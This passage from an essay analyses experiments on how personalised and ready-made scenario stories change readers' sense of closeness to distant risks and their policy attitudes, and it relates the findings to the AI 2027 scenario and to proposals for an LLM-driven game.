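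Ashkinaze and colleagues also changed the questions between the two experiments. The first measured attitudes with only two items, one of which was about how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade. Imagining a long wait for a doctor gives participants no obvious reason to rate that benefit higher. The second experiment used seven items that dealt more directly with the importance of satellite security, spending on it and voting. The researchers checked several other explanations for the gap and found little support for them, but the change in questions makes the two attitude results hard to compare directly.

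The ready-made stories are closer to *AI 2027* than the personalised ones, and their effect can be estimated by subtracting one row of the table from the other. Compared with irrelevant writing, reading the NATO scenario raised closeness by about half a standard deviation and attitudes by only about 0.13. The story about the girl with cancer also raised closeness by nearly half a standard deviation and barely changed attitudes. These figures are approximate because reading and writing are different activities. They suggest that a well-made scenario can make a distant danger feel relevant to many readers without changing what most of them want the government to do.

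Prior knowledge also mattered in the science experiment. The attitudes of people who knew little about the subject shifted by 0.32 standard deviations compared with readers of the ready-made story, while those of people who knew more hardly changed. If AI scenarios work the same way, *AI 2027* will have had little effect on Vice President Vance's existing views about racing China and more on newspaper readers new to the subject, who are also the least able to tell which premises specialists dispute.

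### Details that persuade and details that put people off

In the As-If Machine experiments, some participants praised the same detail that others criticised. In the science experiment, the 14-month wait was the second most common subject of both praise and criticism. Some found that it made the consequences concrete, and others thought no cancer patient would wait so long. Among substantive criticisms of the satellite stories, 37% concerned implausibility, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

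The satellite stories nevertheless changed attitudes more than the science stories did. A story can evidently persuade a group overall even when readers complain that it is implausible. Lifland had worried that critics would pick out a single wild event in *AI 2027* as absurd. They might do so while other readers, or even the critics themselves, still became more concerned about AI.

Some people thought so much about their own predicament that they stopped considering the policy. About 13% of the criticisms in the science experiment were of this kind, and about 17% of the criticisms in the satellite experiment were that the story never explained how the attack had caused the disruption or how better security could have prevented it. Similarly, a mother who reads an AI scenario may wonder what her daughter should study and not consider whether companies should automate AI research.

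The satellite stories also taught some participants how much they rely on satellites, for example to pay by card. About a third of the favourable comments described this discovery. Scenarios probably work best when they reveal a dependency like this, because readers can check it against their own lives without having to trust the writer's forecast.

A personalised story can make an invented danger feel as close as a real one. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that whoever runs such a system controls the scenario and how strongly the AI steers the story. They told participants about the scenario beforehand, but another operator could choose not to. The AI Futures Project's proposed online game, in which language models would play the other characters, would give its designers similar power over what millions of players experienced.

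The experiments measured feelings and attitudes immediately after the task, so they can't show whether the effects lasted. They also didn't measure how likely participants thought a satellite attack or a cut in training grants was. A participant may have reasonably concluded that an attack would affect her badly if it happened, or she may have concluded that one was now more likely, even though six or seven minutes of writing gave her no evidence of that.

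An experiment on *AI 2027* could separate these two reactions. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the full story, a plain list of its premises, or an article on another subject. They could then ask each person how much the issue mattered to them, in how many of 100 futures a theft, a crisis or both would occur, and which premises specialists dispute. If story readers gave higher numbers than list readers and named fewer disputed premises, the story form itself would be making assumptions harder to notice. Asking again a month later would show whether the difference lasted long enough to affect a decision.
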